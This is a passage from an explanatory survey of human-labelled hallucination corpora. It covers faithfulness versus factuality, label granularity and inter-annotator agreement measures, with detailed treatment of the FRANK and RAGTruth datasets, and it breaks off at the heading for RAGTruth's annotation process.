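# Human-labelled corpora of unsupported spans in answers generated from retrieved documents

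## What a span label records and how agreement is measured

Language models often write from documents supplied to them, such as search results, a news article or a restaurant's database record. Their output may contradict those documents or include claims that have no basis in them. Researchers call both kinds of error hallucinations. To study them, several groups have had people compare model outputs with the documents and mark each unsupported stretch of text, called a span. The marked outputs form a span-labelled corpus. Developers use these corpora to train and test detectors, which are programs that predict which answers or spans contain a hallucination. A detector's score is only as meaningful as the labels behind it, so it matters what the annotators had to look for and how often they agreed.

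Many of the answers in these corpora come from retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system keeps a collection of documents outside the model. When a user asks a question, a search component picks out the passages that seem most relevant, and the system gives them to the model with the question so that it can write an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which named the method, describes it as a combination of two memories: what the model absorbed into its numerical weights during training, and the document collection, which people can inspect and can replace when the world changes. According to *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), the method helps a model with questions that go beyond its training data but requires extra storage and computation. Even with the right passage, a model can still write from what it remembers from training,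 misread the passage, or join two facts that the passage keeps separate.

### Faithful and factual

Annotators judge an answer against its source, the text the model was given to work from. An answer is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true, whatever the source contains. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. If a model given this passage writes that water is odorless, its answer is factual but unfaithful. An answer that repeated the passage would be faithful, even though the claim is false.

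A true detail can also come from outside the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article described the choice of a candidate for mayor of London without mentioning the year of the election, and a model's summary added "2016". The year was right, but their definition still counts it as a hallucination because nothing in the article supports it. Three annotators also read 500 summaries written by the BBC's own journalists, and in 76.9% of them all three marked at least one word as hallucinated. These summaries were the opening sentences of the articles, and they often included true details that the rest of the article did not repeat. By contrast, over 90% of the unsupported material that the models added was wrong.

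Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the distinction into symbols. Divide an answer into its separate claims, and write R ⊨ c when the reference text R gives enough evidence for the claim c. The answer is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim for which

R ⊭ c

This condition covers two situations. If R supports the opposite of the claim (R ⊨ ¬c), the claim is a conflict. If R supports neither the claim nor its opposite, the claim is a baseless statement. Neither label depends on whether the claim is true in the world.

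Much of the literature calls conflicts "intrinsic" and baseless statements "extrinsic", after Maynez and colleagues, but the two pairs of terms match only loosely. Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where their material came from. When a model called Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", they classed the phrase as intrinsic because its words and concepts came from the article, although by their own account the article merely fails to confirm it. Under a scheme that reserves "conflict" for contradictions, the same phrase would arguably count as baseless. Counts of the two types should therefore be compared with care across corpora.

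Confusing faithfulness with truth also has measurable effects. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 short answers for factual correctness, then had seven language models label answers from the same set. For most combinations of judging model and answering model, agreement with the human labels rose when the judging model was instructed to assess factual correctness instead of support in the reference answer. They describe faithfulness as often the intended target in RAG and summarization, and do not present this result as an argument against it in general.

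Summarizing a passage and answering from it belong together because in both tasks annotators judge whether a text supports a statement. Bao and colleagues accordingly treat them as one kind of task, although a news article reads differently from three retrieved passages, and models tend to make different mistakes when shortening a text than when answering a question. Readers' tolerance for outside knowledge does vary. Maynez and colleagues saw no consensus among researchers on this, and themselves held that a summary may add background facts if they are true. This is harder to defend for a RAG system, whose users may want answers they can trace to a document.

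### Answers, sentences, claims and spans

An annotator who finds a hallucination can label the whole answer, a sentence, a claim or an exact stretch of characters. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of 17,790 answers labelled span by span, includes an example of the last. A model had to explain how to prepare for an ultrasound. One retrieved passage recommended weeks 20 to 32 for good pictures from a 3D ultrasound, and added that "the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks". The model advised an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked those eleven words as a conflict.

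A label on the whole answer records only that it contains a hallucination. Such labels are quick to assign, easy to compare between annotators, and suited to deciding whether to show the answer to a user. They don't record where the error is, which *MedHal-Loc* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers, treats as a serious gap for anyone auditing clinical text. They can also hide disagreement, because two annotators' labels match even if one objects to the first line of an answer and the other to the last. Still, whole-answer labels suit some errors better than any other unit does. *MedHal-Loc* notes that hallucinations in naturally written answers are often diffuse, meaning that the conclusion contradicts the source but the mistake isn't in any single phrase.

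When annotators label whole sentences, they all label the same list of items, which makes agreement simple to calculate. But a sentence may contain four facts, and if only one is wrong, the label still applies to all four. *Averaging Bias* (2026), which examines faithfulness labels sentence by sentence, acknowledges that smaller units could reveal errors hidden within a sentence, and that splitting text into sentences sometimes produces malformed fragments.

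Labelling by claim means rewriting the answer as short statements that a reader can check one at a time. The ultrasound advice might become "3D ultrasounds are possible between weeks 20 and 32", which the passage supports, and "the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32", which it contradicts. This separates the right parts of an answer from the wrong ones more cleanly than labelling by any other unit. However, it adds a step in which the person or model rewriting the answer may drop or distort something, and a label on a rewritten claim no longer points to particular words in the answer. Valjakka and colleagues point out that claim-by-claim checking in general clarifies what the annotator labels but leaves open whether claims should be judged by support or by truth.

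A span label marks the exact words in an answer that are unsupported, so a reader can see what is wrong and an editor can delete it. Researchers can also combine an answer's span labels into one label for the whole answer, but they can't recover the spans from that single label. Bao and colleagues, for instance, give each summary the label of its worst span. People have produced few span labels. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) counts only two earlier benchmarks with human span labels across more than one task, one of which is *RAGTruth*.

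Span labels are weakest at their boundaries, which corpora define differently. Some let annotators mark any run of characters, while others limit them to whole words, names or sentences. *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, finds that the "span-level" score of a single prediction ranges from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the resolution of the labels and the metric. Comparing span scores from different corpora is therefore almost meaningless unless the label resolution and metric are the same.

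Annotators sometimes agree more when the labels are finer. *LongEval* (2023), a study of how people judge long summaries, found less variation between annotators who labelled small pieces than between annotators who gave an overall judgement.

### Agreement beyond chance

To find out how consistent the labels are, corpus builders have two or more people label some of the same material independently. The simplest measure of the result is percentage agreement, which Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, define as

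Aₒ = (items to which both annotators gave the same label) ÷ (all items)

Some of this agreement happens by chance. Two people who pick at random between two equally likely labels will agree on half of the items, and with three labels they will agree on a third. Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the others. If two annotators each label 95% of the items "supported" and the rest "unsupported" at random, they will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the items.

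Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, removes this free portion:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) ÷ (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₑ is the agreement to expect from chance. For each label, multiply the share of items to which the first annotator gave it by the share to which the second did, and add up the products:

Aₑ = p₁(supported) × p₂(supported) + p₁(unsupported) × p₂(unsupported)

The numerator is the agreement the annotators reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

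Hallucinations are often rare enough for this correction to matter a good deal. Take 100 sentences and two annotators, A and B:

| | B: supported | B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| A: unsupported | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 92 of the 100 sentences, 88 that both called supported and 4 that both called unsupported, so percentage agreement is 92%. Each called 92 sentences supported and 8 unsupported, so chance agreement is 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.853. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46.

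Percentage agreement is 92% but kappa is only 0.46 because the annotators rarely used the label "unsupported" and often disagreed when they did. A and B each marked eight sentences as unsupported, but only four of these were the same. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend reporting agreement on each label separately when one of the two is rare. Agreement on "unsupported", the positive label, is twice the number of shared marks divided by the sum of both annotators' marks: 2 × 4 ÷ (8 + 8) = 0.50. The same calculation for "supported" gives 0.96. Percentage agreement averages the two figures, weighted by how common each label is, so it mostly reflects agreement on the supported sentences. Artstein and Poesio show that kappa comes close to the positive figure when the positive label is rare, and they consider the low value deserved. An annotator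 who marks nearly every sentence as supported will agree with others most of the time, so annotators should be judged on the rare label.

In a more extreme, real case, *BAIT* (2026), a corpus of news passages that trigger cognitive biases in readers, had two annotators look for appeals to popularity in 50 articles. One found them in three articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50, but because chance agreement was 0.87, kappa was only 0.23. The totals imply that their positive labels overlapped on exactly one article.

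The same kappa can also correspond to quite different rates of raw agreement, depending on how common each label is, so readers need the label frequencies to interpret it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.46 for whole-answer labels in a RAG corpus where about 35% of the answers are unfaithful. If the answers used to calculate that kappa had the same mix, the annotators agreed on roughly 75% of them, compared with 92% in the table above.

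There is no agreed standard for how high kappa should be, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of a threshold "little more than a black art". On one widely used scale from medical research, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Content analysts have asked for at least 0.8 but allowed tentative conclusions from 0.67.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, while Fleiss' kappa handles three or more by counting the pairs who agree. If two of three annotators call a sentence supported and the third disagrees, one of the three pairs agrees, so the sentence's agreement is one-third. Fleiss' kappa uses the average over all sentences in place of percentage agreement. It estimates chance agreement from the label frequencies of all annotators combined, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's frequencies separately. Maynez and colleagues calculated Fleiss'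 kappa on summaries in which each word was labelled faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic, and obtained values from 0.67 to 0.73. When their annotators judged whether a hallucinated summary was factually true, the values were 0.88 to 0.91.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement between annotators to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated for any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits corpora in which different people have read different parts. It also allows some disagreements to weigh more than others. A corpus builder could treat "conflict" against "baseless" as a small disagreement, since both annotators saw an error, and "conflict" against "supported" as a large one. Alpha is nearly identical to Fleiss' kappa when all disagreements are weighted equally, but otherwise its value depends on the weights chosen.

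### Where a span begins and ends

All of these coefficients need a list of items that every annotator has labelled, such as sentences. Free spans provide no such list, because nobody can count the spans that an annotator considered and left unmarked, and chance agreement cannot be calculated without them. *BAIT* therefore reports a different measure for its spans, as does *MisSpans* (2026), a corpus of false passages in fake news. Another option is to treat each character as an item. *ViHOS* (2023), a corpus of hateful spans in Vietnamese comments, objects that people mark phrases rather than deciding character by character, and that unmarked characters vastly outnumber marked ones.

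The usual choice is F1, which ignores everything that neither side marked. Let A be the set of characters that one annotator marked and B the set that the other marked. With A as the reference,

precision = |A ∩ B| ÷ |B|

recall = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2|A ∩ B| ÷ (|A| + |B|)

where |A ∩ B| is the number of characters that both marked. Niu and colleagues score detectors in this way, with the human labels as A. Precision is then the share of the detector's marks that people made too, and recall the share of the human marks that the detector found. Between two annotators neither is the authority, but it makes no difference which of them serves as the reference. Swapping them only exchanges precision and recall, as the curators who evaluated *RLIMS-P*, a program that extracts facts from biology papers, observed. The formula is also the same as that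 for agreement on the positive label, with characters in place of sentences.

Suppose two people label the ultrasound answer. One marks "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures" (58 characters), and the other marks only "20 and 32 weeks" (15 characters). With the longer span as the reference, precision is 15 ÷ 15 = 1 and recall is 15 ÷ 58 = 0.26, so F1 is only 30 ÷ 73 = 0.41, even though both annotators found the same error for the same reason and agree on whether the answer is faithful.

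A third annotator might reasonably mark only the word "best", because the advice would have been right if it had promised good pictures instead of the best ones. That mark shares no characters with "20 and 32 weeks", so their F1 is 0. Computing kappa over characters would not help much. In a 600-character answer, the 58-character and 15-character spans give 93% agreement but a kappa of 0.39, and kappa approaches the F1 of 0.41 as the answer gets longer.

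Researchers have several ways to soften this. One is to count any overlap as a match, which would give the first two annotators a perfect score. *MisSpans* reports both exact and relaxed agreement, and the relaxed figure is much higher. Another is to ignore the type of error. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which compares people and language models at this kind of work, computes F1 once this way and once counting overlap only where the types match. The difference between the two scores separates disagreements about location from disagreements about classification. The same paper also uses gamma, an extension of Krippendorff's alpha that first pairs up two annotators' spans and then corrects for chance. Gamma is undefined when one annotator has marked nothing, which happens often where most answers are faithful.

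*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of Arabic answers, reports a kappa of 0.92 for whether an answer contains an error, a kappa of 0.80 for the most detailed error types, and a character-level F1 of 0.88 for the error's location. The figures are high, but they compare the first expert's labels with those from a later verification of labels and span boundaries. If the verifiers could see what the expert had marked, agreement would be easier to reach than between two people working independently.

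### Errors that both annotators miss

None of these measures compares a label with the truth. If both annotators overlook a hallucination, kappa counts the sentence as agreement and F1 leaves it out. Artstein and Poesio illustrate the general point with two witnesses to the same event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

The table of 100 sentences can be used to estimate roughly how many errors both annotators missed, if every mark was right and A and B overlook errors independently. B caught four of the eight errors that A caught, so B seems to notice about half of all errors. B marked eight in total, which suggests that the text contains about sixteen. Together they marked twelve, so both missed about four. Those four are among the 88 sentences that neither marked, which count as agreement. The true number missed is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one reader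 to see tends to be hard for the next. Most of the annotators who worked for Bao and colleagues were specialists in detecting hallucinations, but after the first round of labelling the team still concluded that experienced people can miss them.

Oversights that annotators share matter more for training than scattered slips. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which programs learned successfully from noisy labels when the disagreements followed no pattern, but had trouble with more consistent labels when they did. The simulations concerned disagreements, but a kind of error that annotators regularly overlook is also a pattern, and a detector trained on their labels can learn to overlook it too. If a detector does catch one of the four missing errors, the detection is counted as a false alarm and lowers its measured precision.

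## FRANK: seven types of error in machine summaries

Until about 2020, most researchers who had people check machine-written summaries asked only whether a summary or sentence was right or wrong. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, also asked what kind of mistake it contained. Their corpus, FRANK, holds 2,250 summaries of news articles, and later researchers have often reused its seven error types. Maynez and colleagues had already separated intrinsic from extrinsic errors, and Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020), in *Truth or Error?*, had sorted errors both by how the summarizer produced them and by their effect on a reader. But one person labelled most of the sentences in their study, whereas three people read every sentence in FRANK.

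FRANK's annotators labelled whole sentences rather than spans. Pagnoni and colleagues call a sentence "factual" if it is consistent with the article, which they treat as the truth, so their labels record faithfulness.

### The seven types

Three of the types come from frame semantics, a linguistic theory in which a sentence describes an event, relation or state with a "frame". A frame consists of a predicate, usually the verb, and a set of participants. Some participants are essential to the meaning. An approval, for example, needs someone who approves and something to approve. Details such as time, place and manner are optional. The three types are errors in the predicate, in an essential participant and in an optional detail.

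Two more types come from the study of discourse, meaning the relations between statements. One statement may give the cause of another, give its background, or describe something earlier in time. A sentence that would be accurate on its own can therefore mislead because of what comes before it. The last two types cover sentences that an annotator cannot check, either because the article lacks the information or because the sentence is too garbled to mean anything, so minor grammatical errors don't count.

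Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate all seven error types with one short passage. According to the passage, the FDA (the US drug regulator) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. To make it, scientists had to first sequence the virus's DNA, then identify possible vaccines, and finally run successful trials. Scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, although trials have begun.

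| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The event or relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Entity | An essential participant, or its attributes | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or a similar detail | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely", after a sentence that mentions no scientists |
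| Discourse link | The order or causal link between statements | Scientists must show successful trials and "then sequence the DNA of the virus" |
| Out of article | The article lacks the information | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| Grammar | The sentence is too malformed to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

The boundaries between error types are less firm than they look in the table. The passage mentions that COVID-19 trials have begun, so an annotator could reasonably treat "China" as a wrong participant in a real event and choose "entity". Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) found this ambiguity in FRANK's labels in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. Some entity errors misuse a name from the article and others introduce a new one, even though "out of article" exists for new material. Predicate, entity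 and circumstance errors are therefore mostly, but not always, conflicts, and out-of-article errors are mostly baseless statements.

Pagnoni and colleagues classified errors by type mainly to see which ones automatic detectors miss. They measured how closely each detector's scores matched the human labels, then left out one group of errors and measured again. FactCC, a detector trained on sentences with artificially added errors, could barely detect discourse errors. Pagnoni and colleagues attributed this to its training data, in which the only discourse errors were swapped pronouns.

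### Three crowd workers for every sentence

Pagnoni and colleagues took 250 articles from each of two collections. CNN/DM contains CNN and Daily Mail stories with summaries of about three sentences. XSum, which Maynez and colleagues had studied, contains BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Pagnoni and colleagues gathered the outputs of five summarizers on the CNN/DM articles and four on the XSum articles. This gave them 1,250 summaries for CNN/DM and 1,000 for XSum, with 4,942 sentences in all.

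Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each sentence independently. Each worker saw the article and the whole summary, with the sentence highlighted, and first decided whether the sentence was factual. If it was not, the worker then chose one or more error types, or "other".

The workers had no background in linguistics, so Pagnoni and colleagues trained and checked them carefully. Newcomers took a tutorial that corrected their mistakes, then had to score at least 85% on a test that included every error type. During the real work, workers had to pick out which of three names did not appear in each article. The researchers also ended some summaries with a sentence they had spoiled by negating it, swapping a pronoun, scrambling the words or importing it from another article. The system blocked anyone who failed the name question or caught fewer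 than half of the spoiled sentences.

Workers earned 50% more than what the paper calls the average American minimum wage, with bonuses for scoring at least 60% on the continuing checks and for finishing sets of ten tasks. The bonuses seem to have helped, since fewer than 10% of workers were blocked with them, compared with 30% without. As an example of the cost per summary, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, paid each worker $0.20 to label all the sentences of one CNN/DM summary.

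In a pilot, Pagnoni and colleagues asked workers to rate whole summaries on a scale, but they dropped the scale because agreement was lower and because a rating doesn't show where the error is. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.04 for CNN/DM summaries and 0.22 for XSum when workers used a five-point scale. Most CNN/DM summaries received a 4 or a 5, which left little real difference for the workers to agree about. When 43 of the workers repeated their ratings a week later, the ratings changed by 0.92 points on average.

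### What the summarizers got wrong

Pagnoni and colleagues counted a summary as wrong if most of its annotators found an error in at least one sentence. By that rule, 43% of the CNN/DM summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries were wrong. The table gives this rate for each summarizer, along with the share of wrong summaries that contained each of four error types. A summary can contain more than one type.

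| Summarizer | Articles | Wrong | Entity | Coreference | Out of article | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | CNN/DM | 74.8% | 46% | 15% | 14% | 24% |
| Pointer-generator | CNN/DM | 26.5% | 46% | 39% | 4% | 21% |
| Bottom-Up | CNN/DM | 62.6% | 56% | 17% | 6% | 21% |
| BERTSum | CNN/DM | 27.2% | 37% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| BART | CNN/DM | 23.8% | 25% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| Pointer-generator | XSum | 96.9% | 28% | 1% | 34% | 13% |
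| TConvS2S | XSum | 89.8% | 24% | 1% | 45% | 1% |
| TranS2S | XSum | 96.9% | 32% | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| BERTS2S | XSum | 83.7% | 25% | 0% | 38% | 3% |

Errors appear in 43% of CNN/DM summaries and 92% of XSum summaries, but the gap per sentence is wider, because a CNN/DM summary has about three sentences and an XSum summary has one. Lux and colleagues found that errors in CNN/DM summaries were spread across sentences roughly at random. If the same holds here, about one in six CNN/DM sentences contains an error, compared with more than nine in ten XSum sentences.

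Much of this comes from the task. The pointer-generator can copy words from the article, and on CNN/DM it often copies entire sentences, which are hard to get wrong. When the same design had to compress a BBC story into one new sentence, nearly every summary contained an error. The XSum systems were also trained on journalists' summaries that added details not in the article, which is consistent with the large share of out-of-article errors. Coreference errors are almost absent from XSum because a one-sentence summary has no earlier sentence for a pronoun to refer to.

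The rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. Falke and colleagues had crowd workers check 100 CNN/DM summaries from each of several systems and found errors in 8% of the pointer-generator's summaries and 25% of Bottom-Up's. In FRANK the corresponding figures are 26.5% and 62.6%. The two studies used different samples and workers, but they also asked the workers different questions. A worker who is asked only whether a sentence is correct given the article may accept a "he" with no clear antecedent, which FRANK's instructions count as an error. Lux and colleagues, who separated misleading sentences from malformed ones, found a misleading sentence in 12% of the pointer-generator's summaries and malformed but not misleading sentences in another 26%.

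Even within FRANK, the share of summaries with errors is a little uncertain. Pagnoni and colleagues put it at 60%, but the rates for the two collections imply about 65%. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a collection of six such corpora, counts a summary as consistent if most annotators found no error in it. By that rule, 67% of FRANK's summaries are inconsistent.

### How far the workers agreed

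Fleiss' kappa among the three workers was 0.58 for whether a sentence is factual, and on average 91% of workers sided with the majority. The 91% makes agreement look stronger than it was, because at least two of three people must agree when there are only two possible answers, so the figure can't fall below 67%. It means that all three workers gave the same answer for about 73% of sentences. Two workers picked at random would agree on about 82%.

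Laban and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.53 for FRANK and 0.80 for the corpus of Maynez and colleagues, who used trained annotators.

Agreement on the type of error was lower, with a kappa of 0.39. Pagnoni and colleagues computed it only on sentences that all three workers had called wrong, which are presumably the clearer cases.

The paper also breaks down the cases in which two workers chose the same type and the third chose something else. For every type except "out of article", the dissenter often saw no error. This was most common for coreference, where 69.7% of dissenters marked the sentence as correct. Pagnoni and colleagues noticed the same thing in the tutorials. Someone who has just read the article knows who "he" is, so they don't notice that the summary never introduced him. Workers missed these errors even though the instructions warned about them, so FRANK probably undercounts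 coreference errors.

Other dissenters agreed with the majority that a sentence was wrong but, despite careful instructions, disagreed about whether it contradicted the article or had no basis in it. Where two workers chose "predicate" or "circumstance", the third often chose "out of article".

The figure that people quote most is a kappa of 0.86, which Pagnoni and colleagues call nearly perfect agreement. It compares the majority answer of the three workers with the answers of one expert. This is a different quantity from agreement between two individuals, because taking a majority removes most isolated slips. Suppose each worker is right about 90% of sentences, and their mistakes are independent. Two workers then agree on

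0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of sentences,

which is the rate in FRANK. The majority is right whenever at least two of the three are, which happens for

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97% of sentences.

Such a majority would reach a kappa of about 0.93 against an expert who never errs, while the workers' kappa with each other stayed at 0.58. So 0.86 is good evidence that the pooled labels are usable, but it doesn't show that a single worker's label is nearly as good as an expert's. One expert's labels also can't show how often two experts would have agreed.

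The paper describes the sample as 201 data points (one sentence each) from 10 CNN/DM summaries and 10 XSum summaries. But those twenty summaries would contain only about 41 sentences, since CNN/DM summaries in FRANK average about 3.15 sentences (3,942 sentences in 1,250 summaries) and XSum summaries are one sentence each. The paper probably means 10 articles from each dataset. Ten CNN/DM articles with five summaries each would give about 158 sentences, and ten XSum articles with four each would give 40, for a total of about 198. If so, the expert read sentences about only twenty news stories, and the 0.86 is less reliable than it would be if it came from 201 independent sentences.

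### Do types make the judgement more objective?

Pagnoni and colleagues argue from the 0.86 that breaking factuality into well-defined categories makes the final yes-or-no decision more objective. Their research group, Tsvetshop, repeats this claim on its website in *Factuality Evaluation Metrics*. The evidence is a comparison with Falke and colleagues, whose workers chose between "correct", "incorrect" and "unclear" without any error types. Those workers' combined agreement with expert labels was a kappa of 0.65 with three workers and levelled off at 0.74 with nine.

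However, the two studies differ in much more than the types. Falke and colleagues used untrained workers, while FRANK's workers had passed a tutorial and a test and knew that the researchers were checking them. Falke's expert labels combined two people's judgements, and FRANK's came from one person. Both studies had workers judge one sentence at a time, so that isn't the explanation.

The material also differed, which may matter most. Falke and colleagues tested agreement on 140 sentences, all from CNN/DM, where errors are fairly rare and some are subtle. If the reconstruction above is right, about 40 of FRANK's 201 sentences came from XSum, where almost every sentence has an error. Given the error rates estimated earlier, a worker who rejected every XSum sentence and accepted every CNN/DM sentence without reading any of them would agree with the expert on about 85% of sentences, for a kappa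 of roughly 0.6. Mixing the two collections makes a high kappa much easier to reach, and this also applies to the 0.58 between workers.

The order of the questions also weakens the argument. Workers decided whether a sentence was factual before they chose an error type, so choosing a type could not have influenced that decision. The types could plausibly still help indirectly, by teaching workers during the tutorial what to look for, but then the benefit comes from the training, and a checklist of common mistakes might work as well.

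Lux and colleagues offer some evidence in the other direction. All three labelled sentences with their own detailed scheme, but their kappas were only 0.44 and 0.46 for its two dimensions. They disagreed mostly about whether a sentence contained an error at all. At least one of them had completely overlooked 14 misleading sentences. In 20 other cases, one annotator called a sentence misleading and the other two accepted it, because they differed over whether an edit had kept the original meaning. Detailed categories alone therefore don't ensure agreement on whether a sentence contains an error, even among the people who wrote them.

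To test whether the error types improve agreement, researchers would need to give the same sentences to two groups of equally trained workers, one with the types and one without, and compare agreement within each group. Pagnoni and colleagues did not do this. Without that comparison, FRANK is better evidence for training workers, checking their work and pooling their labels than for sorting errors into types.

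Another reason for caution is that some of FRANK's labels conflict with earlier ones. Maynez and colleagues had already labelled the XSum outputs that went into FRANK. When Tang, Goyal and colleagues merged the two corpora, they found 98 summaries labelled consistent in one and inconsistent in the other, and had to settle these by hand. The corpora share about 1,000 summaries, and roughly nine in ten are labelled inconsistent in each, so even random labels at those rates would disagree only about 165 times. The 98 disagreements therefore imply a kappa of around 0.4. The mix of error types also looked very different in the two corpora, partly because FRANK's categories are hard to translate into intrinsic and extrinsic errors.

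### An old error mix

The nine summarizers date from 2015 to 2020, and large language models have since replaced them. FRANK's error types have remained more useful than its error counts. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024), for example, uses all seven types to classify the errors of later systems.

The mix of errors already differs between older and newer models within FRANK. Seq2Seq, the oldest design, produced grammar so bad that a sentence made no sense in 24% of its wrong summaries, compared with 10% for BERTSum. Errors within a single statement became rarer in BERTSum and BART, so errors of reference and linkage made up a larger share of those that remained, although BART's shares rest on at most about 60 wrong summaries. *FRSUM* (2022), a study of how to make summarizers more faithful, merged coreference, discourse-link and grammar errors into "other"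 because they seldom appeared. That is plausible for grammar errors, but some of the decline in coreference errors could be due to annotators overlooking them, as FRANK's own workers did.

The age of FRANK's summaries matters most when the corpus is used to test detectors. Tang, Goyal and colleagues sorted nine corpora by the generation of the summarizer and scored a range of detectors on each group. On CNN/DM, accuracy was about ten percentage points lower on summaries from BART and its contemporaries than on those from the oldest systems, which often made obvious mistakes such as repeating themselves. Only 250 of FRANK's 2,250 summaries, those from BART, belong to the newer group, so a good score on FRANK mostly shows that a detector can catch the mistakes of systems no longer in use. Researchers still use the corpus this way. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*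 (2025), for example, tests language models on it as critics of faithfulness.

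## RAGTruth: 17,790 answers labelled span by span

The systems that wrote the summaries in FRANK could only summarize. By 2023, general-purpose chat models could follow instructions about any text, and companies were building them into RAG products. Niu and colleagues, nearly all of them at the news company NewsBreak, built RAGTruth from the output of six such models. The corpus is large enough to train a detector as well as test one.

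### Three tasks and six models

RAGTruth has 2,965 inputs in three tasks. In 989 of them, a model answered a question from three retrieved passages. The questions and passages come from MS MARCO, a public reading-comprehension collection, and Niu and colleagues kept only questions about daily life so that the answers would be easier to check. In another 1,033, the model wrote an overview of a restaurant or nightlife business from its Yelp record, which has fields such as parking, reservations, wifi and takeout, plus up to three customer reviews. The other 943 inputs are news articles to summarize, 628 from CNN/DM and 315 recent ones from a news platform.

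Niu and colleagues gave each of the 2,965 inputs to six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. Each model answered each input once, giving 17,790 answers. The hallucinations in them are the models' own errors, not planted ones.

The prompts differed in how strictly they limited the model to its source. For questions, the model had to rely strictly on the passages and say so if they didn't contain the answer. For businesses, it had to use only the data and not make anything up, but it also had to write 100 to 200 words, which may have encouraged padding when there was little data. For news, it only had to write a summary within a word limit.

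### Evident and subtle errors

RAGTruth divides hallucinations into conflicts and baseless information, and each of these into "evident" and "subtle". The examples are from the paper's appendix.

| Type | Definition | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Directly contradicts the source, and is easy to verify | The reservations field is "false" | The restaurant "takes reservations" |
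| Subtle conflict | Departs from the source in a way that alters the meaning, often by swapping a term | A law covers trademarks that are "immoral," "scandalous" or "disparaging" | The third word becomes "disqualified" |
| Evident baseless information | Adds invented or hypothetical details | The takeout field is "true" | Customers can enjoy "takeout and delivery options" |
| Subtle baseless information | Adds inferred details, insights or sentiments, such as assumptions or common norms | A recipe says to stir in onions | The recipe says to stir in "cooked onions" |

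The line between evident and subtle is not very firm. Replacing "disparaging" with "disqualified" counts as subtle, but a reader can catch it by comparing one word, which fits the definition of an evident conflict. The label is harder to defend in another of the appendix's subtle examples, where a reviewer praised a bar's "amazing happy hour" and the model wrote that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. By definition, subtle baseless information consists of assumptions and norms "rather than explicit facts", but an exact timetable is an explicit fact, and nothing in the quoted review supports it.

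The trouble is partly that the definitions combine several criteria. Evident conflicts are easy to verify, while the two baseless types differ mainly in the kind of material the model added. Niu and colleagues also describe the evident types as more severe, but severity is separate from both of these criteria. For example, a wrong happy hour could waste someone's evening, while "cooked onions" is unlikely to mislead anyone.

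The distinction between evident and subtle errors is somewhat related to how hard they are to detect. Niu and colleagues measured how much of the marked text of each type three detectors found. All three found more of the evident text, but the gap varied a lot. GPT-4-turbo, working from a prompt, found 66.3% of the text in evident conflicts and 63.4% in subtle ones, while a Llama-2-13B model trained on the corpus found 38.3% and 2.5%. For baseless information, GPT-4-turbo had the larger gap, finding 60.4% of evident and 49.8% of subtle text, compared with 55.8% and 52.9% for the trained model.

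Niu and colleagues do not report how often two annotators chose the same type. The distinction between conflict and baseless labels is probably safer to use than the one between evident and subtle, though FRANK's workers had trouble with the first distinction too.

### Two annotators for every answer

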